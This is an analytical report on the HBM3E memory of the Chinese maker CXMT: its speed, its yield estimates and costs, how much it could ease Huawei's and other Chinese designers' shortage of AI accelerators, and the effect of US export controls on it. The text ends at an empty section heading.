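A memory maker normally sells the stack at this stage. Another company places it beside the AI processor on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects the two. If the memory fails after that, the customer may also have to throw away an expensive processor. Chip designers therefore test new memory at length before using it in a product, and T-Head and Cambricon have been doing this testing.

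### How fast it should be

A stack's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move each second, follows from two numbers:

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = data lines × speed per line (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines. At 9.2 gigabits per second on each line, it transfers 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 gigabytes per second, or about 1.18 terabytes per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. HBM3 also has 1,024 lines but runs each at 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 0.82 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware lists HBM3E's top speed under the industry standard as 9.6 gigabits per second per line, for a maximum of about 1.23 terabytes per second.

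HBM3E is HBM3 with the same lines running faster (the E stands for "extended"), so a stack that CXMT designed as HBM3E but that can't reach the higher speed is much the same as HBM3. If Reuters' source was talking about bandwidth, "closer to" HBM3 means that CXMT's samples ran below the midpoint between the two generations, which is about 1 terabyte per second, or 7.8 gigabits per second per line. But the source did not give a speed, and may have meant power use or heat as well.

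Another Chinese product suggests that the HBM3E name alone is not a reliable guide to speed. Wccftech reported that the chip packaging company JCET showed what it calls an HBM3E packaging design at Semicon China, with a target of 960 gigabytes per second per stack, or 7.5 gigabits per second per line. That is again slightly closer to HBM3 than to HBM3E. There is no sign that JCET's design is connected to CXMT's memory.

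There is reason to doubt the exact specifications reported so far for CXMT's HBM3E. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian article, gives a speed of 9.2 to 12.4 gigabits per second per line and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. The bandwidth doesn't match the top speed, which would give nearly 1.6 terabytes per second. The figures look like general HBM3E specifications, and Tom's Hardware said in September that the specifications of CXMT's product were unknown.

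Slow memory could have the same cause as a low yield. Dies from one wafer run at different speeds, and because stacked dies have to work together, one slow die can slow the others. CXMT also builds its DRAM with coarser circuits than its rivals do, partly because US export controls limit the machines it can buy. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) call this its "process node deficit" in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*.

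### How small losses add up

Each step in making a stack can ruin it, so the chances of success at each step multiply. An eight-die stack needs eight joints, including one between the lowest DRAM die and the base die. If each joint succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, 85% of stacks survive (0.98⁸). At 95% per joint, only 66% survive.

A small difference in how reliably two factories make each joint can produce a large difference in yield. If bad joints were the only cause of failure, a 70% yield would mean that each of the eight joints succeeded about 96% of the time, and a 25% yield would mean about 84%. SK Hynix's process doesn't divide neatly into eight steps, because it melts all the solder at once, but the arithmetic works for any long chain of steps that all have to succeed.

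The TSVs pose a harder version of the same problem. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT's design has 3,000 per layer, or about 24,000 in an eight-die stack. If one in 100,000 were faulty, about a fifth of stacks would contain at least one fault. If one in 10,000 were faulty, more than nine in ten stacks would. Designers therefore add spare connections and route signals around the broken ones. CXMT may have added more spares in its updated version, although Reuters' source did not say what had changed.

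Taller stacks are harder still. At 97% per joint, 78% of eight-die stacks survive, but only 69% of 12-die stacks.

In May 2024, SK Hynix's head of yield, Kwon Jae-soon, told the Financial Times that the company's HBM3E was close to a target yield of 80%, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024). Yield should have improved since then, but Reuters' sources put it at around 70% more than two years later. The company has since added 12-die stacks, which could have lowered the average, or the 70% may be a cautious guess. In either case, the gap between CXMT and SK Hynix on the same eight-die product could be wider than in Reuters' figures.

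### What the yield figures measure

HardverFokusz.hu gives the most specific but least reliable account of where CXMT's losses occur, with a yield of 30% for wafer processing and 70% for assembly. Multiplied together, these give 21%, close to the article's overall figure of 20% and the bottom of Reuters' range. But the article wrongly says assembly raises the wafer yield by 70%, when assembly can only lower it. The article credits Reuters for the production schedule, but Reuters did not report the split between wafer and assembly yields, and the article names no other source for it. The split may have come from an analyst's note or from guesswork.

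The split would be surprising if it were right, because CXMT has made DRAM dies for years and is new to stacking. Wccftech gave a claimed yield of around 80% for CXMT's DDR5. That memory also seems good. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #17 nm* reported that DDR5 modules with CXMT's chips had passed 9,000 million transfers per second when overclocked, a speed that rivals modules from the big three.

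HBM dies are harder to make than DDR5 dies, but size alone would not explain a fall in yield from 80% to 30%. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, but if the HBM die were twice the size of the DDR5 die, making a good one would be about as likely as making two good DDR5 dies side by side, which is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. TSVs and the higher speed requirement would have to explain the rest. Both could lower the yield, because manufacturers etch the TSVs during wafer processing and a die that is too slow counts as a failure.

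How quickly CXMT can fix the problem depends on whether it lies in the wafers or the assembly. Better bonding machines and practice on the new line in Shanghai might solve assembly problems. Dies that are too slow would need changes to the design or the wafer process, and each attempt means sending new wafers through the whole factory.

Reuters' figures are also ambiguous, because Reuters defines yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, and a chip could be a single die or a finished stack. If only 20% to 30% of *dies* were good, CXMT would have to test the dies before stacking them. Even at 30%, eight untested dies would all be good less than once in 10,000 tries. Assembly would cause further losses. If 85% of stacks survived assembly, CXMT would turn only 17% to 26% of its HBM dies into memory it could sell.

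Nomura's estimate suggests that the figures refer to finished stacks, because it counts what is left after final testing.

The yield also depends on the speed the memory must reach to pass. CXMT could raise its yield immediately by accepting slower memory, and a customer that can't get anything else might agree. If the 20% to 30% that pass only had to reach roughly HBM3 speeds, the yield at full HBM3E speed must be lower. None of the reports gives the speed that CXMT or its customers require.

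### What a low yield costs

Suppose that the yields refer to finished stacks of eight dies, and that a company starts 1,000 of them.

| Yield | Good stacks | DRAM dies used per good stack | Output at a 70% yield, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 3.5 times as much |
| 25% (Nomura) | 250 | 32 | 2.8 times as much |
| 30% | 300 | 27 | 2.3 times as much |
| 40% (Morgan Stanley) | 400 | 20 | 1.75 times as much |
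| 70% (SK Hynix, estimated) | 700 | 11 | The same |

By Reuters' figures, SK Hynix would therefore get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good units as CXMT from the same number of starts. The gap in cost per good unit may not be quite as large, because a die that fails early wastes only its share of a wafer, while a stack that fails the final test wastes all its dies, the base die and the assembly work. CXMT may also be able to rework some failures. Reuters' source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory but gave no price.

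Making HBM also reduces CXMT's sales of ordinary DRAM, which it is selling at record prices, because wafers used for HBM can't be used for DDR5. On profit alone, it would make little sense to use them for a product that mostly fails.

CXMT has good reasons to make HBM3E even though most of it fails. Chinese chip designers are so short of HBM that they may accept expensive memory. Production also helps engineers raise the yield, because they find the cause of a fault by comparing many failures, and a few samples don't provide enough.

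According to 장, MyDrivers defended CXMT's yield by citing reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. That is hard to believe of SK Hynix, whose yield was close to 80% by May of that year and whose earlier yield the industry had guessed to be 60% to 70%. It is more plausible for Samsung, which struggled for much longer to get its HBM3E approved by Nvidia. Low yields are normal at the start of production, but SK Hynix, the market leader, does not seem to have had one this low for long, if at all.

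### The gap to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

Tom's Hardware reported in September that all three large memory makers were mass-producing HBM4. Samsung had said in July that it was selling more HBM4 and had sent major customers samples of the next version, HBM4E. The Korean report *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) described Samsung and SK Hynix as expanding HBM4 supply while CXMT still had to stabilise its HBM3E production.

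| Generation | Data lines × speed per line | Bandwidth per stack | CXMT | The three leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 × 6.4 Gbit/s | 0.82 TB/s | Samples sent to Huawei; mass production delayed | Previous generation |
| HBM3E | 1,024 × 9.2 Gbit/s | 1.18 TB/s | Samples; limited production probably since November 2026 | Most of their HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 × 8 Gbit/s | 2.05 TB/s | No reported product | Mass production |

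HBM4 has twice as many data lines, so it is much faster even when each line runs slower. A CXMT stack that performed like HBM3 would move about 40% as much data per second as the HBM4 in the table.

Reuters put CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial production, and Notebookcheck put it about two behind. The larger estimate makes sense if CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3. 고 put CXMT's yield up to 50 percentage points below SK Hynix's, using the lower end of Reuters' range. Using Morgan Stanley's estimate instead, the gap would be 30 points.

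MyDrivers estimated that CXMT was about two years behind. The gap looks slightly longer than that, because SK Hynix was already close to its target yield two and a half years before CXMT's reported November start.

Even if CXMT's HBM3E is slow, the gap is less damaging commercially than it sounds because customers are still buying that generation in large amounts. HBM3E brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in the Reuters report.

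CXMT has also moved quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, which describes the market as of November 2025, placed CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind the leaders. It said reaching HBM3E and HBM4 would be a tremendous achievement for China. By August 2026, CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

장 reported that some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027. MyDrivers argued that making the first working product is the hard part, and that Chinese companies are good at expanding production afterwards. They have done it with batteries and solar panels, and CXMT has done it with DDR5. But if Nomura's estimate is right, CXMT would have to double its yield in about six months to reach 50% by June, and more machines don't help if most of what they make still fails. The forecast is more believable if Morgan Stanley's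 estimate of 40% is right.

Even a 70% yield would only match what SK Hynix is thought to achieve now on HBM3E, which SK Hynix is replacing with HBM4. To catch up, CXMT would also need to make HBM4, which has twice as many data lines in each stack and a more complex base die. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the HBM4 base dies for SK Hynix, and CXMT would need to make its own or find a Chinese company that could.

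## How far CXMT's memory eases China's AI chip shortage

CXMT's HBM3E could help Chinese chip designers significantly in 2027, but they will remain far behind Nvidia. If CXMT expands HBM production as fast as analysts expect, even at a 20% yield it would make roughly enough to replace the foreign memory Huawei is using up. A 70% yield in 2027 would still support less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

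### Two views of the new memory

The Information presented CXMT's small-scale production as a possible way to ease a main constraint on Chinese AI processors. Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, is more optimistic about the company as a whole. He thinks CXMT's lack of advanced chipmaking tools is pushing it towards new designs that its rivals will put off, and that this could help it "leapfrog" them.

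The optimists' best argument is how much the memory shortage limits output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), calculates that in 2026 Huawei could make more than 5 million units of the Ascend 910C, then its most capable AI accelerator, if it had memory for every processor China could produce. With the memory SemiAnalysis expected it to have, Huawei could make about 300,000.

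The main opposing view comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, quotes Laila Khawaja, research director at Gavekal Technologies, calling the remaining gap between Chinese and foreign memory makers "hard to close". Wang and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, expect CXMT to keep most of its wafers for ordinary DRAM, which earns more per wafer than HBM at today's prices and fits over three times as many bits on each wafer.

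The two sides disagree less than it seems. Epoch AI also regards HBM as the main limit on Huawei in 2026, and expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028. Much of the dispute depends on whether one measures China's progress by how many more accelerators it gets or by how close it comes to Nvidia.

Analysts also differ on how much HBM China would make in 2026. The highest of three estimates is 7 million "dies", from *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). The paper's calculation uses eight stacks per accelerator and works only if "dies" means stacks.

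| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese-made HBM | Accelerators it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million stacks | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1 million stacks in finished Huawei chips | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |

The highest estimate now looks much too high, because in late November Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Even Epoch AI's figure may be too high, since Huawei's newest accelerator, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of the year. But Grunewald and Akula also expected Chinese production to fall far short of demand, so nobody in the table expected the shortage to end in 2026.

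### The export rule of December 2024

China needs its own HBM because the US Commerce Department restricted exports of it on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth, and that China could use such models for military and intelligence work, cyber operations and mass surveillance.

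The rule applies to stacks above a certain "memory bandwidth density":

density = bandwidth of the stack (gigabytes per second) ÷ its area (square millimetres)

Exporters need a licence for memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to the law firm Covington (2024), this covered every HBM stack in production at the time. An HBM3E stack moves about 1,178 gigabytes per second. Assuming it measures 11 by 11 millimetres, which is close to the usual size, its density is about 9.7, almost five times the threshold.

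Korean memory falls under the rule too, because the United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. By default, the department refuses licences for companies headquartered in China and approves them for foreign companies that operate there and have no Chinese parent.

An exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3 if the seller has its headquarters in the United States or a partner country, has no Chinese parent, and ships the memory directly to the site that will package it with a processor. On the same 11-by-11 footprint, a density of 3.3 works out to about 400 gigabytes per second, a third of HBM3E's speed, so the exception does not help a Chinese designer who wants modern memory.

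Covington explains that once a manufacturer has built HBM into a chip, the controls for processors and computers, not the density test, determine whether the finished product needs a licence. Smugglers soon exploited this difference.

### Stockpiles and the grey market

The rule took effect immediately, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which had failed to get its memory into Western accelerators and had stock to sell. American officials had also been signalling the controls for nine months, according to Grunewald and Akula.

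Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks of memory, so the stockpile of 13 million stacks is enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of the stockpile went to Huawei and that the supply will run out by the end of 2026. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E and doesn't suit the 950DT.

After the deadline, some HBM still reached China attached to other chips. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the stacks and reuse them. SemiAnalysis believes this trade ended in 2025. But in June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices, partners in third countries and partly assembled modules.

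The amount of smuggled HBM is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it could supply 80,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026, but calls this figure highly speculative. The estimate is based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Two Reuters reports, in September and October, said that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the normal price, which suggests that supply is limited.

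### What the shortage does to prices

On 10 September, Reuters reported that four Chinese chip designers had raised their prices because of memory costs. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% above its price two months earlier, depending on the contract. Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20% to 30%. Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made similar increases.

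Older Huawei products have become more expensive too. The 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, and the 950PR, a cheaper version of the 950DT, rose from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, reports a larger increase over the summer for the top model. The two reports may have used different starting dates or contracts.

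The export rule can't explain all of the Chinese price increases, because memory is short everywhere. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers learned in August that many of its servers would cost over 15% more, also because of memory. The Chinese increases are larger, though, as one would expect if Chinese designers face both the worldwide shortage and the export controls.

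The price increases also weaken one of the selling points of Huawei's 950DT, its memory bandwidth per dollar. At the prices Epoch AI had assumed, $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips were equal on this measure. At $37,000, the 950DT offers only a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300.

Shortages are limiting sales as well as raising prices. Popa reported that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 processors, partly by giving up processors it had planned to use itself.

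### How many accelerators CXMT could supply

The number of accelerators that CXMT's memory can support follows from a short formula:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × overall yield ÷ (dies per stack × stacks per accelerator)

Overall yield here means the share of HBM dies on the wafers that end up in working stacks. In June, Wang and colleagues modelled an overall yield of about 25% for CXMT's HBM3, with 35% of dies passing and 70% of stacks surviving assembly. Reuters later reported a similar yield of 20% to 30% for HBM3E.

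These are the other inputs:

- **Wafers:** Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027, up from about 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator. It says that these adjustments cut its 2026 result to a quarter, which implies about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000. The same method gives about 385,000 for 2027, assuming steady growth.
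- **Dies per wafer:** 500. This is an assumption, based on a die of about 11 by 11 millimetres and some waste at the wafer's edge.
- **Dies and stacks:** Epoch AI thinks the 950DTs made in 2026 have four stacks of eight dies each, or 32 dies.

The 90,000 wafers for 2026 hold 45 million dies. At a 30% yield, 13.5 million of those dies end up in good stacks, enough for about 420,000 accelerators at 32 dies each.

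The table also converts the 2027 results into "H100 equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which began shipping in 2022. A 950DT has about half the processing power of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

| Overall yield | 950DTs in 2026 | 950DTs in 2027 | 2027 output in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's 2026 output |
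|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280,000 | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 3% |
| 30% | 420,000 | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 4% |
| 70% | 980,000 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 9% |

Comparing CXMT's 2027 output with Nvidia's 2026 output overstates CXMT's relative output, because Nvidia is also growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028.

Epoch AI's own result for 2026 is a check on the assumed 500 dies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, plus everything that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer with a tenth of CXMT's output, makes. For Huawei's older chips, it assumed that a fifth of the packages fail when the memory and processor are joined. If the same share fails here and the yield is 25%, the formula gives Huawei 239,000 950DTs, almost exactly Epoch AI's 240,000.

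The wafer forecast is the weakest part of the 2027 figures. CXMT would have to put more than four times as many wafers into HBM as in 2026, while ordinary DRAM is more profitable. Wang and colleagues, who made the forecast in June, already assumed that the Chinese government would push CXMT towards HBM. If CXMT used half as many wafers for HBM as forecast, every figure for 2027 would halve.

The number of accelerators CXMT could supply with memory depends on their design as well. Huawei also plans a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, which probably needs four stacks of 12 dies. The same supply of dies would be enough for only two-thirds as many of these, even if the taller stacks were no harder to build. It would be enough for half as many accelerators that use eight stacks of eight dies.

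### What that means for Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Most of them contain no Chinese HBM.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

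Together these have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The units with Chinese HBM account for about a seventh of that computing power.

CXMT may have helped Huawei more in 2026 with ordinary memory than with HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR chip uses something like LPDDR, the DRAM found in phones, and that CXMT could have supplied it. Huawei designed the 950PR to process a user's request before the model starts to answer. That step needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer, so slower memory reduces performance less.

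In 2027, Huawei will have to do without most of the foreign HBM that went into the 910C. It would need nearly 700,000 950DTs to replace the computing power of those 430,000 910C chips. If CXMT met the wafer forecast but its yield stayed at 20%, Huawei could make about 770,000 950DTs after allowing for other customers and packaging losses, barely more than it needs to replace the 910Cs. At a 30% yield, it could make about 1.15 million, which would let its output grow.

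The best argument that CXMT's HBM is important is that, without it, Huawei's production of its better accelerators would probably fall sharply once the stockpile ran out. CXMT could keep that production going even if most of the HBM it made were unusable.

### Why customers would accept it

A low yield is mostly the manufacturer's problem, because customers receive only the stacks that pass testing. The 70% or 80% that fail still affect customers by raising the price and reducing the supply.

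Chinese AI chipmakers can afford to pay a high price for HBM. A 950DT sells for more than 250,000 yuan and cannot work without its four stacks, which comes to more than 60,000 yuan in sales per stack. Grey-market HBM already costs several times the normal price, and a buyer can't rely on getting the same type next month. CXMT could charge well above SK Hynix's price and still be cheaper than the grey market.

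Designers can probably also tolerate slower memory. The 950DT's listed bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, or 1 terabyte per second per stack. Standard HBM3 would reduce the total by 18%, to about 3.3 terabytes per second. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei to use custom CXMT memory that doesn't follow the industry's standard connections, and this may avoid some of the loss.

But customers have other options. Wang and colleagues think Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. They expect only Huawei, Cambricon and some start-ups to adopt CXMT's memory, although Alibaba's T-Head has also been testing it. AI companies may also be able to buy Nvidia processors. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February that the Trump administration had decided to allow sales to China of the H200, which is faster than the H100. But Beijing is pressing companies to replace Nvidia's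 products, which protects the market for Chinese accelerators even when they are slower and more expensive.

CXMT does not treat Huawei as a favoured customer. Reuters reported in July that CXMT had been raising the prices it charged Huawei for memory for months and had refused Huawei's demand for relief. In June it had also ordered engineers from an equipment vendor with close ties to Huawei to leave its factory floor in Hefei. CXMT is therefore unlikely to sell HBM cheaply to help China's AI industry unless the government forces it to.

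### Processors and packaging

More memory helps only if China can make enough processors to go with it. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces most of them, and analysts disagree about how many it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of these to make millions of Ascend dies a month. They expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

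JP Morgan's analysts are more cautious, according to 3DTested. They estimated that Cambricon would get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. They thought SMIC takes about six months to finish a chip, and that packaging and assembly take two more. On that schedule, if a designer ordered more processors in January because CXMT had more HBM, it could not sell the finished accelerators until about September.

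Huawei also obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, but Patel and colleagues expected that supply to run out by mid-2026. SMIC has to replace it using a less mature process. For the 950, Huawei switched from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

Packaging could also limit output. Each 950DT combines two processor dies and four memory stacks, and one bad connection can ruin all six. Epoch AI says its estimates would be upper limits if packaging or processor supply ran short before memory did.

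The weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more as memory becomes easier to get. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times and the gap in computing per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, which would still leave Nvidia with about 100 times as much computing power. Nvidia's faster chips will therefore offset most of what Huawei gains from extra memory.

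Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, but chips with Chinese HBM would still reach only 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 when measured by bandwidth. Bandwidth may be the fairer measure for generating text, which depends heavily on it.

### Other Chinese sources of HBM

Huawei says it has its own memory, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but it has not said who makes either. HiZQ may well contain CXMT dies, since Epoch AI expects CXMT to be the 950DT's main Chinese supplier. If so, Huawei's HBM and CXMT's are largely the same supply, and adding them together would double-count it. If Huawei or another partner makes the dies, China has more HBM than calculated above.

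Tom's Hardware was surprised that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, because Huawei was supposed to use its own types of HBM in the Ascend 950 series. A shared supply would explain this, though Huawei might have been comparing its options.

Besides CXMT, Epoch AI's estimates up to 2028 include only one Chinese HBM maker, XMC, which is a small producer. Two other DRAM companies, JHICC and SwaySure, could have significant HBM capacity by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for that year, China's manufacturers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

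The flash-memory maker YMTC could help with assembly. It has years of experience joining whole wafers by their copper contacts, without solder, and Tom's Hardware saw this as the main reason for a possible HBM partnership with CXMT. Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents on the technology, according to Chen. Chinese equipment makers, including Naura, are also developing machines to assemble HBM stacks.

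These efforts could make China's supply less dependent on one company. None of them is likely to produce large volumes before CXMT does.

### What would settle the question

The number of good stacks CXMT sells in 2027 would be the clearest evidence of how much its memory eases the shortage. If the wafer forecast is right, CXMT would make about 4.8 million good stacks at a 20% yield, about 7.2 million at 30% and about 17 million at 70%. China used up most of its 13 million stockpiled stacks over roughly two years, or about 6.5 million a year. If CXMT sells much less than that, its HBM will not make up for the lost foreign supply, and those who call it marginal will have been right. Sales above 10 million would mean CXMT had removed much of the limit on Chinese accelerators, though Nvidia would still be far ahead.

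CXMT may not publish such a number, but prices would give some indication. If Chinese HBM became plentiful, the grey-market premium should shrink, and Huawei and Cambricon would find it harder to keep raising their prices. Falling memory prices worldwide could have the same effect, so the gap between Chinese and foreign prices would be more informative than the Chinese price alone.

Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50% by the middle of 2027, which would double its output from the same wafers compared with a 25% yield. CXMT would also give up less by making HBM, so it might devote more wafers to it. Counterpoint Research is watching CXMT's yield on 12-die HBM3 stacks. A good yield on those would make Huawei's 144-gigabyte 950DT practical. If CXMT achieves a good yield only on eight-die stacks, Huawei would be limited to the smaller version.

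Independent analysts can also take accelerators apart and identify the memory inside. When they did this with a Huawei 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Finding CXMT dies in a 950DT would show that the company's HBM had moved beyond samples into a finished product. Analysts would learn little about volume from a single chip, since Huawei may use several suppliers for the same model. They would need to find CXMT's memory in accelerators from different production batches, and preferably in Cambricon's or T-Head's products as well as Huawei's.

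## Whether US controls have slowed CXMT

US export controls have probably slowed CXMT's memory production and made it more expensive, but they have not stopped the company from reaching newer generations. One of the controls, the ban on selling HBM to China, has even helped CXMT by leaving Chinese chip designers with few other suppliers. Nobody can measure either effect exactly, because nobody knows how CXMT would have developed if it could buy any equipment it wanted.

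### The disagreement

People who want tighter controls blame CXMT's progress on gaps in the rules. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that when allies are slow to copy American controls, China uses the delay to stockpile equipment. Advocates of tighter controls can also point to Reuters, which put CXMT at least one generation behind in HBM and found that limits on equipment made it harder to catch up. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, went much further on 12 November, urging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology (Shepardson 2026, *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*).

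Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. He was talking about AI processors, which he wanted to sell to China, but his argument may apply even better to HBM. CXMT can find buyers despite its low yield because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. If SK Hynix could sell to them freely, few would have much reason to buy from CXMT.

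A third group mainly wants more memory on the market. Apple is the most prominent member, and its best argument is that CXMT had a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so cutting its output during a shortage would raise prices for everyone, including Americans. The trade association SEMI warned the Treasury secretary in July that government attempts to manage memory prices or production would make the shortage worse, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026). But SEMI also represents CXMT's three big rivals, so it was asking the government to leave the market alone, not endorsing CXMT.

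The first two groups are partly arguing about different rules. The equipment controls may have slowed CXMT by limiting what it can make, while the HBM ban may have helped it by limiting what its customers can buy from other suppliers.

### How the equipment controls affect DRAM

DRAM makers lower their cost per bit mainly by shrinking the memory cells so that more fit on each wafer. Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of the cells. For their newest DRAM, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use both immersion DUV machines, the best of the older kind, and EUV machines, which print finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

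CXMT therefore has to print its finest layers in several passes with immersion machines. Each pass adds time, cost and a risk of defects. Larger cells also make HBM harder to produce, because a die of the same capacity takes up more silicon. Drilling and stacking the dies requires different machines, so a lithography ban would not directly stop CXMT from practising those steps.

The Commerce Department began restricting equipment for advanced Chinese memory plants in October 2022. For DRAM, it set the threshold at 18 nanometres, measured as half the distance between repeating lines on the chip. Because companies have some freedom in how they label a process, Commerce switched to physical measurements in December 2024 and tightened them a month later. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* still gives the threshold as "sub-18nm DRAM", which is now shorthand.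 Under one of the current tests, DRAM counts as advanced if a die holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die measures about 67 square millimetres, so it holds about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre, and American suppliers need a licence to equip a plant that makes it.

The December 2024 rules went beyond lithography. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes eight new entries on the control list and changes to eight existing ones, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software. Commerce also extended its authority over foreign-made equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers, which have their own controls.

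CXMT can still buy many foreign machines for plants that make only older products, such as DDR4, that fall below the threshold. The limit is hard to enforce because a company can move a machine from an old production line to a new one. Foreign engineers can also still service some of the equipment CXMT already owns.

Stockpiled machines help for a while, though there is no public count of how many CXMT has. Within a few years, a lithography machine needs spare parts and servicing by its maker's engineers. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt a company with a large stockpile more than another ban on new sales would.

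Chinese equipment makers can replace some of the rest. Naura and AMEC sell machines for etching silicon and depositing thin films, and both are much closer to matching their foreign competitors than any Chinese lithography company is. CXMT had engineers from a Huawei-linked equipment vendor in its Hefei factory until it sent them away in June 2026, so it has evidently been trying domestic machines. Immersion lithography machines are harder to replace, and Congress has made them its main target.

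### Why CXMT is not on the Entity List

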